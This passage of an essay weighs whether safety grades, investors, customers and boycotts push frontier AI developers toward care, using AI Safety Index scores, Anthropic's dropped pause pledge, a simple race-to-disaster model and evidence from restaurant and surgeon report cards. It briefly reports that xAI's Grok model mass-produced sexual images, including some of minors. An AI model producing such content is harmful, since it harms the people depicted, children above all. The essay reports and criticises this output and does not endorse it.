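The race to the top also requires companies that lose staff over safety to respond by becoming more careful. Sam Altman accepted that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", but the company dissolved the team Leike had led. Departures can even make a company less careful, because the people most likely to leave over safety are also the most likely to object from inside, which Hirschman called "voice". If one careful developer attracts all the careful researchers, the other developers will be left with less careful ones.

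### What changed between editions of the Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded developers four times, so readers can check whether the others are catching up with the leader. The table's figures come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Most of the first edition's letter grades come from *AI Safety Alert*, a United Nations University commentary.

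| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | D- | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | D | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Between July 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's lead over the companies just behind it shrank, from 0.54 to 0.38 over OpenAI and from 0.88 to 0.65 over Google DeepMind. But the average for these seven developers rose only from 1.40 to 1.47, after reaching 1.64 in December 2025. A race to the top should also raise the weaker companies' scores, but xAI's fell by almost half.

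Small changes in these scores mean little, because the institute increased the number of indicators from 33 to 37 over the three later editions and some of the reviewers changed. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then halved within a year, probably at least as much because of changes in the grading as because of anything DeepSeek did.

Meta rose from sixth place in December 2025 to fourth in July, but it would have done so even without improving, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below its December score of 1.10. Only 0.07 had separated fourth place from sixth in December. Meta's score did rise by 0.22, mostly through a fuller safety framework and better disclosure, though its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-.

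Law and new management explain Meta's improvement better than pressure from customers does. California's rules took effect between the two editions, and European enforcement was about to begin. The reviewers also noticed a change in Meta's attitude to advanced AI after it reshuffled its leaders. Most people use Meta's AI for free, so few of them could have rewarded the company by subscribing.

xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Its grade for governance fell from D to F and its grade for information sharing from C to D. Reviewers criticized it for reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images, including some of minors, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. California's law applied to xAI throughout 2026, so having to publish a framework did not stop its other practices from getting worse. Investors didn't stop them either. SpaceX, its owner, listed in June at a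 valuation that Khomyn gives as $1.77 trillion. The new grades came out a month later, but much of the conduct behind them was already public. (SpaceX's value also depends on rockets and satellites, so xAI's safety record could have mattered to investors without showing up in the total.)

In December 2025 the institute presented its survey as another sign of progress. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Not all five were new, since OpenAI had answered that summer and xAI had answered every earlier survey. The new participants were Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Five companies answered again in 2026, with Meta replacing xAI.

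Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may be right, but he has an interest in the survey's success, and completing it is one of the easiest ways for a company to raise its grade. No law required companies to answer, and few customers could have known whether they had. Companies more likely answered because being marked down was embarrassing or because employees wanted them to take part.

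Whistleblowing policies are a better test of whether the Index changes anything, because the institute made the same request of four US developers. In July 2025 it asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full policies, as OpenAI had done after a scandal over its exit agreements. A year later only Anthropic had done so, though Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details. Anthropic's publication is the most direct example of one developer catching up with another's practice. Even here the law may have helped, since California had passed new protections for whistleblowers in the meantime.

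### Anthropic's value and its pledge

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares the dates and finds that Anthropic's value rose when it weakened its safety commitments. If investors rewarded strong commitments, its value might have fallen. The table combines the paper's figures with two funding rounds from 2024 and 2025 and the valuation at listing that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) give in *AISN #86*.

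| Date | Anthropic's safety commitments | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First policy, with an implied duty to pause | About $4 billion |
| October 2024 | Vaguer thresholds; SaferAI cuts its rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 | About $18 billion |
| October 2025 | SaferAI cuts its rating to 1.7 | About $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Pause pledge ends | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Pledge not restored | $965 billion |
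| November 2026 | Pledge not restored | $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic became about 375 times more valuable while it weakened and then dropped its promise to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that the market rewards visible safety, such as the refusal to drop limits on military use, but has no way to reward restraint in training decisions. The essay also argues that a company whose valuation depends on fast growth would lose too much by promising to stop.

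Both arguments are plausible, but these dates can't establish either. Better models would produce the same pattern even if the pledge and the valuation were unrelated. They bring in more revenue, which raises the valuation, and they come closer to the thresholds, which makes a promise to pause more expensive to keep. OpenAI's value rose from $86 billion to more than $1 trillion over roughly the same period, so investors were paying more for AI developers in general.

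The dates can't show that the pledge was worthless to investors either. Anthropic might have raised money at a valuation of $400 billion in February if it had kept the pledge, or $300 billion if everyone had expected it to pause. It ended the pledge in the same month as that funding round and in the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon, and the dispute improved its reputation with many customers. Six valuations of one company aren't enough to separate these effects.

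The figures rule out the strong claim that when a developer weakens a commitment, investors will reliably punish it enough to make its value fall. Public criticism didn't prevent the listing. On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on Anthropic's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have now signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work for the organization.

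### Whether the money also speeds up the race

Some critics object to rewarding any frontier developer, even the most careful one. They argue that the money pays for computing power and researchers as well as safety tests, so it helps to build more dangerous models sooner, and rivals then hurry to keep up. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel in 2024, told TIME that being early to market with the best model has a clear economic advantage, but that safety researchers become more confident in a model the longer they can test it.

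Defenders reply that a developer gains influence by being one of the leaders. It can study the most capable models, show that a safeguard is affordable, and speak to governments with more authority than a company with few users. The spread of safety frameworks is some evidence for this. Governments might not have asked other developers for a framework like Anthropic's if Anthropic had been a small laboratory with no competitive product.

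*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model that helps test the two views. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing.

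Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth nearly *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore cuts corners to win whenever

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. The table uses *e* = 0.5. All the figures are invented to show how the model works, so the chances of disaster are not forecasts.

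| Situation | Lead | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Money raises the leader's capability by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Money raises the runner-up's capability by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Money raises the runner-up's capability by 0.4, so it leads | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

In this model, money for the leading developer makes the world safer because a bigger lead gives it time to be careful. Money for a runner-up is dangerous if it makes the race closer. Customers who switch from the leader to a more careful developer just behind it narrow the gap in two ways, because the leader loses their money and the runner-up gains it.

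The model assumes that all teams fear disaster equally and take risks only to win, which leaves out the main reason for preferring a careful developer. Suppose one developer is careless and would choose a safety level of 0.1 however far ahead it was. If it wins, the chance of disaster is 90%. A careful developer with a lead of 0.2 over it can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win, which lowers the chance to 70%. Helping the careful developer take the lead is then worthwhile, although the careless rival still forces it to take far more risk than it would like.

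Unlike the developers in the model, real ones sell products for years instead of racing to a single finish, and good safety work sometimes speeds them up. Still, the model gives buyers a reason to consider a developer's competitive position as well as its intentions. Money for a careful developer does the most good if that developer already leads by a wide margin or soon will, and may do harm if it only brings the developer level with its rivals. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these is happening, especially when companies keep their most capable AI systems to themselves. This is a reason to be tentative about the overall effect, and to prefer rewards with conditions over money that the developer can spend on anything.

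### Grades and boycotts in other industries

AI developers are few and their grades are recent, so the best measurements of what ratings and public pressure do come from other industries.

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants cards with letter grades for hygiene to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated the cards' effects using differences in when cities in the county adopted them and whether they were voluntary at first. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also found a 20% drop in hospital admissions for food-borne illness.

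That last result hasn't held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) added more years of data and more illness records. It found that Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak shortly before the cards appeared, so illness would have fallen anyway. Illness fell just as much in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. The cards may well have changed where people ate and how restaurants scored, but there is no longer good evidence that they made people healthier.

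The AI Safety Index, like the hygiene cards, turns a hidden quality into a letter grade. But Los Angeles sent inspectors into the kitchens, while the institute relies on what companies publish, so even a clear rise in grades wouldn't prove that the risk had fallen. Customers will also probably respond less to an AI grade than diners did to the cards. Diners saw the card just before they chose a restaurant, and they were the ones who would get sick. A chatbot subscriber sees no grade when signing up and bears almost none of the risk personally.

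Report cards for heart surgeons had a worse outcome. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after bypass operations. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients were healthier, as measured by hospital spending in the year before treatment, which was roughly 4% to 5% lower. Sicker patients had worse results, and costs rose. A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die, even if the state adjusts the rate for how ill patients were.

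AI developers have even more control over what outsiders measure, because they choose many of their own tests and decide what the results mean. GovAI describes a similar incentive in Anthropic's old policy. Reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had. Buyers who punish developers for reporting dangerous capabilities would strengthen that incentive. It would be better to reward developers for finding and publishing bad news, and to judge them by how they respond to it.

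Companies may also be able to improve their grades without much sacrifice, since the institute advises each one on changes that would raise its score "with relatively modest effort". These changes can be worth making, but a company that makes all of them may still refuse the one difficult change that matters most.

Boycotts usually hurt companies more through embarrassment than through lost sales. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) covers more than 100 US boycotts reported in national newspapers from 1990 to 2005. Roughly a quarter of them won some concession. Companies gave way more often when the boycott got a lot of media attention and when their sales or reputation had already been falling. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) found that targets' share prices fell by nearly 1% for each day of national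 press coverage.

King could study only boycotts that reached the newspapers, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably much lower. And a company that conceded might already have been planning the change. The findings fit the events of March 2026, when OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract within three days although the boycott had barely reduced its revenue. Frontier developers are as famous as any company King studied, and more of them now have a share price that can fall. But a campaign over testing commitments would get less press coverage than one over autonomous weapons, so it would probably achieve less.

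### Market reward and rules for everyone

A public good, such as street lighting, benefits everyone whether or not they have paid for it. Khomyn argues that AI safety is a public good, so buyers and investors will always provide too little of it, and recommends compulsory independent testing before a powerful model is released. Dario Amodei made a related point to TIME in 2024, saying that markets handle many things very well but that the risks of AI acting on its own are among the exceptions.

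Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a set of safeguards would cost the industry $1 billion a year and spare each of the world's 8 billion people $2 of expected harm, a total of $16 billion. If a billion people use AI, a rule that added $1 a year to each user's bill would cover the cost, and every user would come out $1 ahead. But if only one user paid the extra $1, it would prevent $16 of expected harm spread over 8 billion people, and that user would get back about two billionths of a dollar. A selfish user would therefore vote for the rule but refuse to pay voluntarily.

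Khomyn goes further and says that without government standards, investing in safety will lose developers money. That claim is too strong, because customers pay for reliability and some will pay a little to protect strangers. But payments to protect strangers are likely to fall far short of the $16 billion in this example, and they will go to safeguards that customers can see.

In the race model, a common rule can also reduce risk in a way that rewards can't. In the starting case, with a lead of 0.2, the leader could stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.4 or lower. If the law requires at least 0.5 from everyone, the runner-up can no longer win by going below that, so the leader can choose 0.7, above the legal minimum, and stay ahead. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%.

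A rule that binds only the leader has the opposite effect. The leader must choose at least 0.5, so the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.3, and would rather do that than lose. This raises the chance of disaster to 70%. Anthropic gave this argument for ending its unilateral pledge, and it is Khomyn's reason for wanting an international agreement that includes China. But the argument depends on the size of the lead. With a lead of 0.3, the leader would choose 0.6 even without a rule, so a rule that bound it alone would do no harm. A developer that is well ahead therefore has a weaker excuse for not holding itself to a higher standard.

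Laws also arrive slowly, while buyers can respond within a week. Anthropic admits that government action has been slower than it hoped. The laws that do pass may require too little. Most of the rules now in force require documents instead of a minimum level of safety.

Rewards and rules can strengthen each other. A developer that adopts a safeguard and keeps its customers shows legislators that the safeguard is affordable. Having paid for it, the developer has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay too. GovAI argues that if competition stops Anthropic from promising more, the company should push harder for strong regulation, and in March 2026 it thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of that. Amodei's call in the autumn for binding rules was closer to what GovAI had asked for.

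Voluntary safety work can also weaken the case for a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that toxic emissions fell faster in US states where environmental groups had more members, which gave companies more reason to fear new rules. They argue that companies clean up partly to make such rules less likely. For AI, that would mean the threat of a law produces some of the improvements that buyers later reward. If those improvements persuade legislators that no law is necessary, the careful developer may keep its customers, but nothing will require xAI or DeepSeek to make the same improvements.
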